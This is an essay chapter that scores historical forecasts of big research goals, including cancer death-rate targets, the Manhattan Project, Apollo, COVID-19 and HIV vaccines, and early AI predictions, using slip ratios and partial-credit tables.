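In 1996 the board of the American Cancer Society challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Byers, Wender and colleagues (2016), in *The American Cancer Society challenge goal to reduce US cancer mortality*, found that the rate had fallen by 26 per cent, a little over half of what the society wanted. The results differed greatly from one cancer to another:

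| Cancer | Fall in death rate among men, 1990–2015 | Fall among women |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| Bowel | 47% | 44% |
| Prostate | 53% | – |
| Breast | – | 39% |
| All others | 13% | 17% |

Lung cancer deaths fell much less among women because women had taken up smoking later than men. The society also aimed to cut new cases by 25 per cent, but its *Progress Report* (2016) projected a fall of about 15 per cent.

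In a press release, the American Cancer Society (2016) called the results "a glass half full" and argued that the best goals "stretch the limits of what might actually be achieved". A forecaster should expect goals of that kind to fail more often than not.

In February 2003, Andrew von Eschenbach, a surgeon who had become director of the National Cancer Institute in 2002, told its advisory board that the institute's goal was to "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer ...", as The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) reported. None of the board members questioned him about the goal at the meeting.

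Von Eschenbach said he was not promising a cure. In an interview with the institute's own newsletter (Miller 2003, *2015*), he said doctors would eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that people would live with them as they do with diabetes. He thought this was feasible because knowledge was growing exponentially, and he compared that growth to a penny that doubles every day and is worth more than $5 million after a month. As evidence, he cited the number of papers published on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 by 1971 to almost 1.5 million by 2003.

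Those numbers imply that the total doubled about every nine years. At that pace it would double only once or twice more by 2015, so the penny was a poor comparison. More papers also don't necessarily mean more treatments, and a second paper on the same gene may help patients much less than the first. Markram's chart of computing power had a similar weakness.

The science historian Robert Cook-Deegan told The Cancer Letter that eliminating suffering from cancer would seem to require eliminating cancer. He predicted "regret in 2016" and summed up the earlier promises as "Been there, haven't done that." Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

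### The Cancer Moonshot

In February 2022 President Joe Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a research programme he had led as vice-president, with the goal of at least halving the American cancer death rate within 25 years (by 2047).

Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years would require it to fall by about 2.7 per cent a year. It fell by an average of 1.3 per cent a year between 1991 and 2023, and the American Cancer Society measured a fall of 1.5 per cent a year between 2001 and 2013. At that faster pace, the rate would fall by about 31 per cent in 25 years. *Shooting for the Moon*, by Banik, Ruan and colleagues, studied a similar goal for Canada and found that existing measures could prevent around 30 per cent of cancer deaths by 2050.

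New treatments would have to make up the difference, and they may also have to replace some of the gains from the decline in smoking. Siegel and colleagues report that the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1964 to 11 per cent in 2023. Lung cancer deaths should keep falling for years as former smokers' risk declines, but the smoking rate cannot fall by another 31 points.

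The American Cancer Society has also set a new goal of cutting the cancer death rate by 40 per cent between 2015 and 2035. It based the goal on applying trends among college graduates to the whole population (American Cancer Society, 2019). This is closer to the outside view than von Eschenbach's penny was, because one large group of Americans had already shown what was possible. The goal still requires a fall of about 2.5 per cent a year, and the society would have to find a way to make everyone else as healthy as graduates.

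### Giving credit for partial success

On a yes-or-no score, the American Cancer Society's goal for 2015 and von Eschenbach's both count as failures, though one was far more realistic than the other. A simple alternative is to divide the change that happened by the change that someone promised:

partial score = fall in the death rate by the deadline ÷ fall promised

Each promise can be scored by dividing the actual fall in the death rate by the promised fall. The American Cancer Society's goal scores 26 ÷ 50, or 0.52, and the National Cancer Institute's goal for 2000 scores about 3 ÷ 50, or 0.06. Von Eschenbach promised a fall of 100 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, the rate fell by about 17 per cent between 2003 and 2015, so his promise scores 0.17. The promise for 1976 scores zero because the death rate was still rising. None of the four promises was met, but their average score is about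 0.19, or about a fifth of what was promised.

This method works for cancer because preventing half as many deaths is worth about half as much. It would make no sense for a Moon landing, and little for a simulated brain. It also gives people credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Many Americans had quit smoking before 1996, so the death rate would probably have fallen substantially even if the American Cancer Society had set no goal. Anyone can also get a perfect score by promising very little, as the target in Healthy People 2000 shows.

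Partial progress can also improve an estimate of the final delay. If the death rate keeps falling by 1.5 per cent a year, it will reach half its 1990 level in about 2041. That would be 45 years after the American Cancer Society announced its goal, instead of the planned 19, and the slip ratio would be 2.4, compared with only 1.6 to date.

A single figure for all cancers hides large differences between them. A promise made in 1996 to halve deaths by 2015 would have succeeded for prostate cancer and come close for bowel cancer. Some cures would barely affect the total. In 1993 cancer killed 1,699 American children under 15, out of about 530,000 cancer deaths at all ages, so curing every one of them would have lowered the total by 0.3 per cent. Predictions about particular cancers would have made weaker slogans, but they would have been easier to make and fairer to judge.

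### Scoring the claims

The rows overlap, as in the earlier tables, because most of them concern the same death rate. The table includes Healthy People 2000 because leaving out a goal that succeeded would bias the count. Each slip ratio applies to the whole goal, with no credit for partial progress.

| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Partial score | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
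| US Congress: the conquest of cancer | 1970 | 1976 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | 0 | At least 56 ÷ 6 = 9.3 |
| National Cancer Institute: death rate halved | 1985 | 2000 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | 0.06 | At least 41 ÷ 15 = 2.7 |
| Healthy People 2000: no more than 130 deaths per 100,000 | 1990 | 2000 | Impact | Reached by 1995 | 1 | At most 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |
| American Cancer Society: death rate halved from 1990 | 1996 | 2015 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | 0.52 | At least 30 ÷ 19 = 1.6 |
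| Von Eschenbach: no suffering or death from cancer | 2003 | 2015 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | 0.17 | At least 23 ÷ 12 = 1.9 |
| American Cancer Society: death rate cut by 40% from 2015 | 2019 | 2035 | Impact | Not yet due | None yet | None yet |
| Cancer Moonshot: death rate halved | 2022 | 2047 | Impact | Not yet due | None yet | None yet |

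## Programmes that succeeded quickly: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and COVID-19 vaccines

A fair count should also include programmes that succeeded, scored the same way against prior estimates. By that measure, the atomic bomb was late, the Moon landing was on time and the COVID-19 vaccines were early.

### The atomic bomb

The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists advising Britain's Ministry of Aircraft Production, began its study of uranium "with more skepticism than belief" and ended it convinced that a bomb was possible. The explosive would be uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. A piece above a certain critical mass would explode in a chain reaction, so a gun could set off the bomb by firing two smaller, stable pieces together. The hard part was separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British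 company, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

An American bomb of this type destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, four years after the committee's July 1941 report. The report had promised a bomb in two and a half years, so even the best-known crash programme in history overran its early estimate by 60 per cent, a slip ratio of 1.6. The ratio for Markram's promise of a simulated human brain is 1.7 and still rising, because the promise has not been met.

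In the committee's defence, its estimate assumed that no major unforeseen difficulty would arise, and the members warned that any considerable delay would postpone the bomb by the same amount. A draft reached Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, that July, according to a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. But the US Army did not set up the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, until August 1942. Counted from then, the work took three years and the ratio falls to 1.2, so the right score depends on the question being asked, as it did for the fusion plan of 1976.

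The committee's forecast of production was less accurate. It expected one plant to supply enough uranium for three bombs a month. At the end of 1944, Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, expected a second uranium bomb before the end of 1945 and later ones about every sixty days, a sixth of the committee's rate (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

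Groves's forecast for the first uranium bomb was very accurate. He wrote that it should be ready about 1 August 1945, and the Army dropped it on 6 August. But he was forecasting only seven months ahead, for a design he thought so reliable that it needed no full-scale test. The project's hopes for the plutonium bomb were less accurate. Plutonium emits stray neutrons that would start the reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, so the designers had to compress it with explosives instead, a method called implosion. They had hoped to have an implosion bomb in late spring 1945, and they tested the first on 16 July.

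### The Moon landing

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Only one American had been to space by then, on a flight that lasted 15 minutes. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, about five months before the deadline, even though a fire had killed three astronauts in 1967 and kept Apollo crews on the ground for more than a year and a half.

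Kennedy's date was a goal rather than a forecast. Like the date that Congress later adopted for conquering cancer, it was a round number chosen by politicians, so a forecaster could not have told the two apart by their form alone. But NASA's engineers had to build much larger and more reliable versions of rockets and capsules that already flew, whereas cancer researchers in 1970 did not yet understand the disease they were supposed to cure. Kennedy also named an event that nobody could redefine later, which the Human Brain Project and Helion did not do.

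### Forecasts of a COVID-19 vaccine

Scientists released the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised their first vaccine against it, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Medical Xpress (2020) gives the previous record for developing a vaccine as four years, for mumps. Several groups of forecasters made predictions in the spring and summer of 2020, and most of them expected a vaccine to take longer than it did.

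The firm Good Judgment pays people with strong forecasting records, whom it calls superforecasters, to predict events for clients. Bloomberg Businessweek (2020) reported that on 25 May they saw a 9 per cent chance that the United States would distribute enough COVID-19 vaccine doses for 25 million people by the end of March 2021, and a 37 per cent chance that it would do so after March 2022 or never. A week earlier, they had put the second probability at 51 per cent. The country passed that total before the end of March 2021.

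Vaccine specialists did somewhat better. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 of them, with a median of 25 years' experience, in June and July 2020. Their median best guess was that a vaccine would be available to the general public in September or October 2021, and they thought summer 2021 was the earliest likely date. They gave a 40 per cent chance that the first large North American trial would fail. All American adults were eligible for vaccination by 19 April 2021. The same team put the questions to about 2,000 ordinary Americans and Canadians. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports medians of August and September 2021 for this group, so the specialists were no more accurate than the public on this question.

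Anthony Fauci, who headed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), was right to be optimistic about a COVID-19 vaccine. In late May he said there was a "good chance" of one by the end of the year. Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, contrasted this with the view of a superforecaster who expected one in mid-2021. Fauci's institute was developing a vaccine with the company Moderna, so he had a reason to sound hopeful, but he also knew more than most people about how the work was going. Always discounting forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome would have led to the wrong conclusion in this case.

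*Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, by McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, provides the most detailed record, based on monthly surveys of a panel of experts and trained forecasters. In June 2020 the panel's median date for an approved vaccine in the United States or the European Union was May 2021, and in July it was April 2021. The next two surveys separated the two routes to approval in the United States. In August the median was February 2021 for emergency authorisation and July 2021 for the standard process, and in September the medians were January and October 2021. The panel was even less accurate on efficacy. In August it expected a vaccine with emergency authorisation to be 50 per cent effective, and the Pfizer vaccine turned out to be 95 per cent effective.

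McAndrew and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have relied on the history of vaccines that went through the normal process. If so, taking this outside view made their forecasts too late, but not by much. A forecaster who used only the mumps record would have named January 2024 at the earliest. The June panel expected approval about 16 months after the sequence came out, and it took 11. The panel had therefore already made most of the necessary adjustment, and its 80 per cent range, from November 2020 to August 2022, included the actual date. All these forecasts concern a single event, so the error that many forecasters shared does not show that experts are usually too pessimistic.

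### Why there is still no HIV vaccine

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. In her statement, which McGinnis (1984), a federal health official, sent to colleagues, she said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official paper from the same day, stated more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing in that time.

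Heckler's claim was about testing a vaccine, not having one that worked, and researchers met it late. NIAID opened its first trial in August 1987, 40 months after the announcement, which gives a slip ratio of 1.7. IAVI's *40 years of AIDS vaccine research* also lists a slightly earlier trial, which a researcher named Zagury ran without regulatory approval.

In his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland*, President Clinton (1997) recalled Kennedy's goal and asked the country to develop an AIDS vaccine within a decade. He offered "no guarantees" but said that it was "no longer a question of whether". There is still no AIDS vaccine. The best result so far came from a trial of more than 16,000 adults in Thailand, in which vaccinated people had 31 per cent fewer infections, according to NIAID's *An Empirical Approach to HIV Vaccine Development*. A modified version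 of that vaccine then failed in South Africa. Gray (2026) expects it will be at least five years before another trial tests whether a vaccine prevents infection.

Three things made a COVID-19 vaccine easier to develop. The most important is that most people who caught the virus recovered, which proved that the immune system could defeat it (Johnston, Scarlatti and colleagues, 2021, *HIV vaccines*). A vaccine only had to produce a similar response in advance. People almost never clear HIV on their own, and *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* describes the search for an HIV vaccine as an attempt to create immune responses "that nature has not learned to produce".

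Researchers also knew which part of the COVID-19 virus to target. The virus enters cells using its spike protein, and antibodies that block the spike stop it. The spike changes shape easily, so designers had to lock it into the form it has before it meets a cell. Physics Today's *R&D on today's coronavirus vaccines started in 2013* (2021) traces this stabilised spike, which the Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson vaccines all use, to work that began seven years before the pandemic. The first HIV vaccine trials also used a protein from the virus's surface. Fauci told Lederman and Greenspan (2024), in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, that he and his colleagues had "naively" expected it to produce protective antibodies, as similar proteins do for most other infections. But HIV's surface protein varies greatly between strains, and sugars cover its weak points. According to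 aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026), the parts that the immune system responds to first act as decoys, because antibodies against them work on few other strains.

The third advantage was that companies already had ways to deliver a vaccine, such as messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a viral protein. This explains the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines better than their success. Johnston and colleagues note that researchers had explored some of the same methods for HIV without producing a working vaccine. The centre that Clinton announced in his speech also helped design the stabilised spike, so part of the money for an HIV vaccine helped speed up the COVID-19 vaccines.

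Neither effort nor talent explains the difference well. Funders spent more than $800 million on HIV vaccine research in 2019 alone, although Johnston and colleagues think drug companies had too little financial incentive to commit fully. *Pandemics and the English Language* notes that researchers of comparable skill have worked on HIV for almost 40 years and on malaria for at least 60.

The history of vaccines made many people too optimistic about an HIV vaccine in 1984, because vaccines had worked against so many other viruses, and too pessimistic about a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, because vaccines had always taken years. In both cases, whether patients recover from the disease was a better guide than the record of vaccines in general. Doctors had known of AIDS for only three years by 1984, so Heckler's advisers had less chance to learn whether patients recover than the forecasters of 2020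 did.

Progress against HIV, like the progress against cancer that came from reduced smoking, came from something other than the promised cure. Lenacapavir, a long-acting injection, gave complete protection in a trial among women, which Fauci praised in the 2024 interview. Such drugs now make a vaccine harder to test, because it would be wrong to withhold them from volunteers.

### What the successes had in common

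The programmes that succeeded seem to have met four conditions: scientists already knew the principles, there was a single end point that everyone could check, the funding came through, and several teams tried different approaches at once. Each condition probably helps, but some programmes that met it still failed or ran very late.

Other programmes have failed or run late despite having known principles, a clear end point or steady funding. The MAUD Committee was sure of the principle behind the atomic bomb, although nobody could test it on a small scale. Fusion researchers have even more reason to be sure of theirs, because hydrogen bombs have released fusion energy since the 1950s, but there is still no fusion power station. The National Cancer Institute's plan to halve the cancer death rate by 2000 failed even though it had a clear end point that anyone could check against published figures.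 The Soviet Union had both known principles and a clear end point when it tried to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, but its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights. The National Ignition Facility was funded throughout its ten-year delay, and HIV vaccine research also continued to receive funding.

The case for parallel approaches looks better at first. The Manhattan Project worked on uranium and plutonium together, so the trouble with plutonium did not endanger the whole programme. Kane and colleagues counted 22 COVID-19 vaccines in human trials by the time of the 2020 expert survey, and the number mattered because not all of them worked. Although CureVac's vaccine used messenger RNA for the same stabilised spike as Pfizer's, it was only 48 per cent effective. If it had been the only candidate, the experts' caution would have seemed justified.

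But parallel approaches help only if they can fail for different reasons. Five independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If one obstacle can stop all five, the chance may be no better than for a single attempt. HIV researchers have tried vaccines based on proteins, modified viruses and combinations of the two, and all have failed because the virus is so variable. Apollo hardly relied on parallel approaches, since in 1962 NASA chose one way of reaching the Moon and stuck to it.

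The four conditions together may be a better guide than any one of them. The efforts to simulate the brain, build a fusion power station, conquer cancer and make an HIV vaccine each lacked at least one, and the Human Genome Project, which had all four, finished early. But the list comes from programmes already known to have succeeded, and with so few cases another list might fit equally well. Even if AI development meets all four conditions, that is only modest evidence that it will succeed quickly.

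The quick successes were mostly the last stage of slower ones, so it may be more useful to ask how much of the work was finished before anyone named a date. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission before the MAUD Committee met, rockets were putting satellites into orbit before Kennedy spoke, and the stabilised spike protein existed before the pandemic. Measured from 2013, the COVID-19 vaccine took about seven years rather than 11 months.

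### Scoring the claims

The table includes the HIV claims for comparison. A working vaccine counts as a capability because it has to protect people, while a vaccine for testing counts as a deliverable because it only has to exist. The four COVID-19 rows concern one event, so they are not four independent successes. The due date for group forecasts is the median. The superforecasters' median, about January 2022, is estimated from the probabilities they gave for September 2021 and March 2022.

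| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee: material for a uranium bomb | July 1941 | End of 1943 | Deliverable | Bomb used in August 1945 | 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6, or 1.2 from the Army's start |
| Groves: a uranium bomb | End of 1944 | August 1945 | Deliverable | Used on 6 August 1945 | About 1 |
| Kennedy: a Moon landing | May 1961 | End of 1969 | Deliverable | Landed in July 1969 | 8.2 ÷ 8.6 = 0.95 |
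| Heckler: an HIV vaccine ready for testing | April 1984 | 1986 | Deliverable | First NIAID trial in August 1987 | 3.3 ÷ 2 = 1.7 |
| Clinton: an HIV vaccine | 1997 | 2007 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 29 ÷ 10 = 2.9 |
| Fauci: "good chance" of a COVID-19 vaccine | May 2020 | End of 2020 | Capability | Authorised in December 2020 | About 1 |
| Superforecasters: COVID-19 doses for 25 million Americans | May 2020 | About January 2022 | Capability | Reached before the end of March 2021 | At most 10 ÷ 19 months = 0.5 |
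| McAndrew's panel: an approved COVID-19 vaccine | June 2020 | May 2021 | Capability | Authorised in December 2020 | 5 ÷ 11 months = 0.5 |
| Kane's experts: a COVID-19 vaccine for the general public | June–July 2020 | September–October 2021 | Capability | Open to all American adults in April 2021 | 10 ÷ 15 months = 0.7 |

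## Early AI programmes and predictions

Researchers have been predicting the arrival of thinking machines since the 1950s, so AI has its own record to compare with those of fusion and genome medicine. The most famous predictions were far too early, but they were less typical of the field than people usually assume, and some later forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### The founders' predictions

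Artificial intelligence got its name from a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people to spend two months on how to make machines use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these that summer. The prediction is too vague to score, but John McCarthy was disappointed. Fifty years later he explained that "AI is harder than we thought", as quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI predictions for Open Philanthropy.

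The organisers believed the main obstacle was writing the programs, not computing power. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another organiser, still thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. Markram later made the opposite mistake with his simulated brain, expecting computing power to make up for missing knowledge.

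In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who had turned to computing, gave a speech written with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
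4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

In a 1994 interview with Stewart for Omni magazine, *Herbert A. Simon*, Simon said that all his predictions except the one about chess had come true by 1967, though he allowed that people could quibble about "most" in the fourth. His evidence on music was that several professional musicians had listened to pieces by a computer at the University of Illinois, without knowing what they were, and found them "aesthetically interesting". By that standard, the music prediction had come true before he made it, because the extracts from his 1957 speech in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include a remark that a competent judge already found that computer's music aesthetically interesting.

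Computers took longer to prove an important new theorem than Herbert Simon claimed. Programs were proving known theorems in the 1950s, but a good candidate for an important new one came only in 1996, when an automated prover solved the Robbins problem in algebra, as the 1997 post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* points out.

Simon admitted to Stewart that his chess prediction was wrong "by a factor of four" and said it would take 40 years instead of ten. Three years later, and 40 years after the speech, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon's excuse was that he had expected many more people to work on computer chess. The original prediction did not include that condition, so it counts as a miss. In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise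 in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Simon also predicted that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and in jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. But comparative advantage concerns relative costs. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary can still gain by hiring one. So Simon could expect people to keep those jobs while believing, as he wrote, that machines would be able to do them.

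In 1967 Minsky predicted that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997. AI systems can now do so much intellectual work that his description is arguably true, about 30 years after that deadline.

In 1962, the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. His central date for this was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier guess.

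### How typical the optimists were

The most extravagant early prediction may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". This does not prove that Minsky was misquoted, but the evidence that he made the prediction is too poor to count it against him.

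Muehlhauser concluded from histories of the field and original documents that excitement about human-level AI peaked once, between 1956 and 1973, although people often dismiss new forecasts by saying that AI has gone through repeated bouts of hype. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task. Some of them made money, and one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn that expectations were too high.

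Even in the first period, many experts were cautious. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct.

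The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27 per cent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. The respondents apparently had no options between 20 and 50 years, so the median is rough, but it has held up far better than Simon's or Good's dates.

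The famous predictions are a biased sample, because people who volunteer a forecast in public tend to have something exciting to say. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, their predicted dates are roughly a decade earlier than those of similar people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser's study is also limited, as he acknowledges, because he did not search systematically and already knew the outcome when he judged which sceptics had been right.

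### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, fits the definition of a moonshot much better than a speech or a summer workshop does. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

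JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) described a new kind of computer that Japanese planners expected to be in wide use in the 1990s. People would talk to it in everyday language, and it would learn, make associations and draw inferences. The planners also hoped it would help Japan save energy and care for an ageing population.

They chose to build it on *logic programming*, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. This takes many small inferences, so the project devoted much of its effort to machines that could perform them in parallel. COMPUTE! (1983), a computer magazine, reported a target of a billion inferences per second, when large computers could perform at most 100,000.

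The engineers built a parallel inference machine, which the project's *R&D History of the FGCS Project* calls the fastest symbol-processing machine, and an operating system for it. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised them for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software. But the talking, learning computers did not appear. A June 1992 New York Times article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the results. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

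One problem was that the computer industry had gone in a different direction since 1982. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, added that the project had reached its technological goals without showing that logic programming was better than the alternatives, partly because its engineers had developed applications in "an artificial setup" instead of with people who needed them. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* blamed a framework better suited to industrial development, arguing that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance. That criticism seems too strong, because the project planned each of its three stages in detail only at the end of the one before, though it did not use that freedom to abandon logic programming. A faster inference machine also could not supply the huge amount of everyday knowledge a computer needs to follow a conversation.

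Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) defend the project in *Japan's technology policy*, arguing that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that the main purpose was basic research for the world's benefit. International research was one of the aims in 1981, but the planners also wrote that the project would help Japan's computer industry and give the country bargaining power. As with the Human Brain Project, the later defence leaves out some of the aims that the project missed while keeping those it met.

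The American response included Strategic Computing, a large Defense Department programme to develop intelligent machines. According to the Times article, the programme's aims included tanks that could navigate on their own. Its researchers built an experimental vehicle that could follow a road, but the army did not get a self-driving tank. Driving across open country requires a machine to recognise what it sees, a task Shannon had considered unusually hard for existing computers.

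Computers that hold a conversation came into wide use after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They rely on neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, not on the logic programming that the Japanese planners expected. The planners were right that people would want such machines, but wrong about when they would arrive.

### Ninety-five forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study AI forecasts as a group. Two researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer in a survey.

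Armstrong and Sotala found little agreement about when AI would arrive. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Forecasters most often chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as in 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also rejected the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

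The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, and several people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation:

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
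|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Some groups are tiny, but the groups clearly differ. The difference does not show who is right, because AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction but maintained the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree widely and many of their past predictions have failed.

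The data cannot show much about accuracy, because only 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed by 2012 and most of the others were not yet due. Armstrong and Sotala thought it a bad sign that the failed forecasts resembled the rest, but forecasts with the nearest dates fail first. If forecasters in 2000 had split evenly between dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, every failure by 2012 would have been a ten-year forecast, however accurate the others were. The median predicted date was 2030, which does not seem unreasonable now.

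It can be rational to keep predicting AI in "twenty years". Suppose a researcher believes that AI depends on a missing idea and that the chance of someone finding it in any given year is 3.4 per cent. The chance of success within 20 years is then about 50 per cent. If ten years pass without the idea and the researcher learns nothing else, the chance of success within the next 20 years is still about 50 per cent. This reasoning may apply to a problem that needs an insight, but it would be a poor excuse for delays at ITER, whose builders know what they have to assemble.

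### Go

Sceptics have misjudged dates too. Simon told Stewart that Dreyfus had seemed pleased when a ten-year-old beat an early chess program, and that a newer program beat Dreyfus soon afterwards.

The clearest case is Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In July 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that it might take ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

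Coulom made this error despite knowing the subject as well as anybody. Deep Blue had won by searching through huge numbers of moves, which works badly in Go, and progress with the methods of 2014 was slow. AlphaGo's designers trained neural networks to recognise promising moves and positions, so the program had far fewer to search. Nobody forecasting from existing methods could have allowed for this.

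Many early researchers made a related mistake in believing that a program able to play chess brilliantly would reveal the principles behind all intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so even someone who had correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 1997 could have been badly wrong about what would follow.

### Scoring the claims

The table omits the disputed quotation from Life and the self-driving tanks, for which the Times gave no date. People remember Simon's and Hut's predictions because they were so wrong, so the table exaggerates the usual error in both directions. The predictions about general machine intelligence from Simon, Good, Minsky and the 1972 survey overlap heavily.

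| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal: a significant advance in one summer | 1955 | 1956 | Capability | Too vague to score; McCarthy was disappointed | None |
| Simon and Newell: a computer as chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Capability | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 40 ÷ 10 = 4 |
| Simon and Newell: an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Capability | Robbins problem solved in 1996 | 39 ÷ 10 = 3.9 |
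| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1957 | 1967 | Capability | Disputed | None |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories as programs | 1957 | 1967 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 69 ÷ 10 = 6.9 |
| Simon: machines able to do any human work | 1960 | 1980 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 66 ÷ 20 = 3.3 |
| Good: an explosion of machine-led progress | 1962 | 1978 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 64 ÷ 16 = 4 |
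| Minsky: AI "substantially solved" | 1967 | About 1997 | Capability | Arguably reached by late 2026 | About 59 ÷ 30 = 2 |
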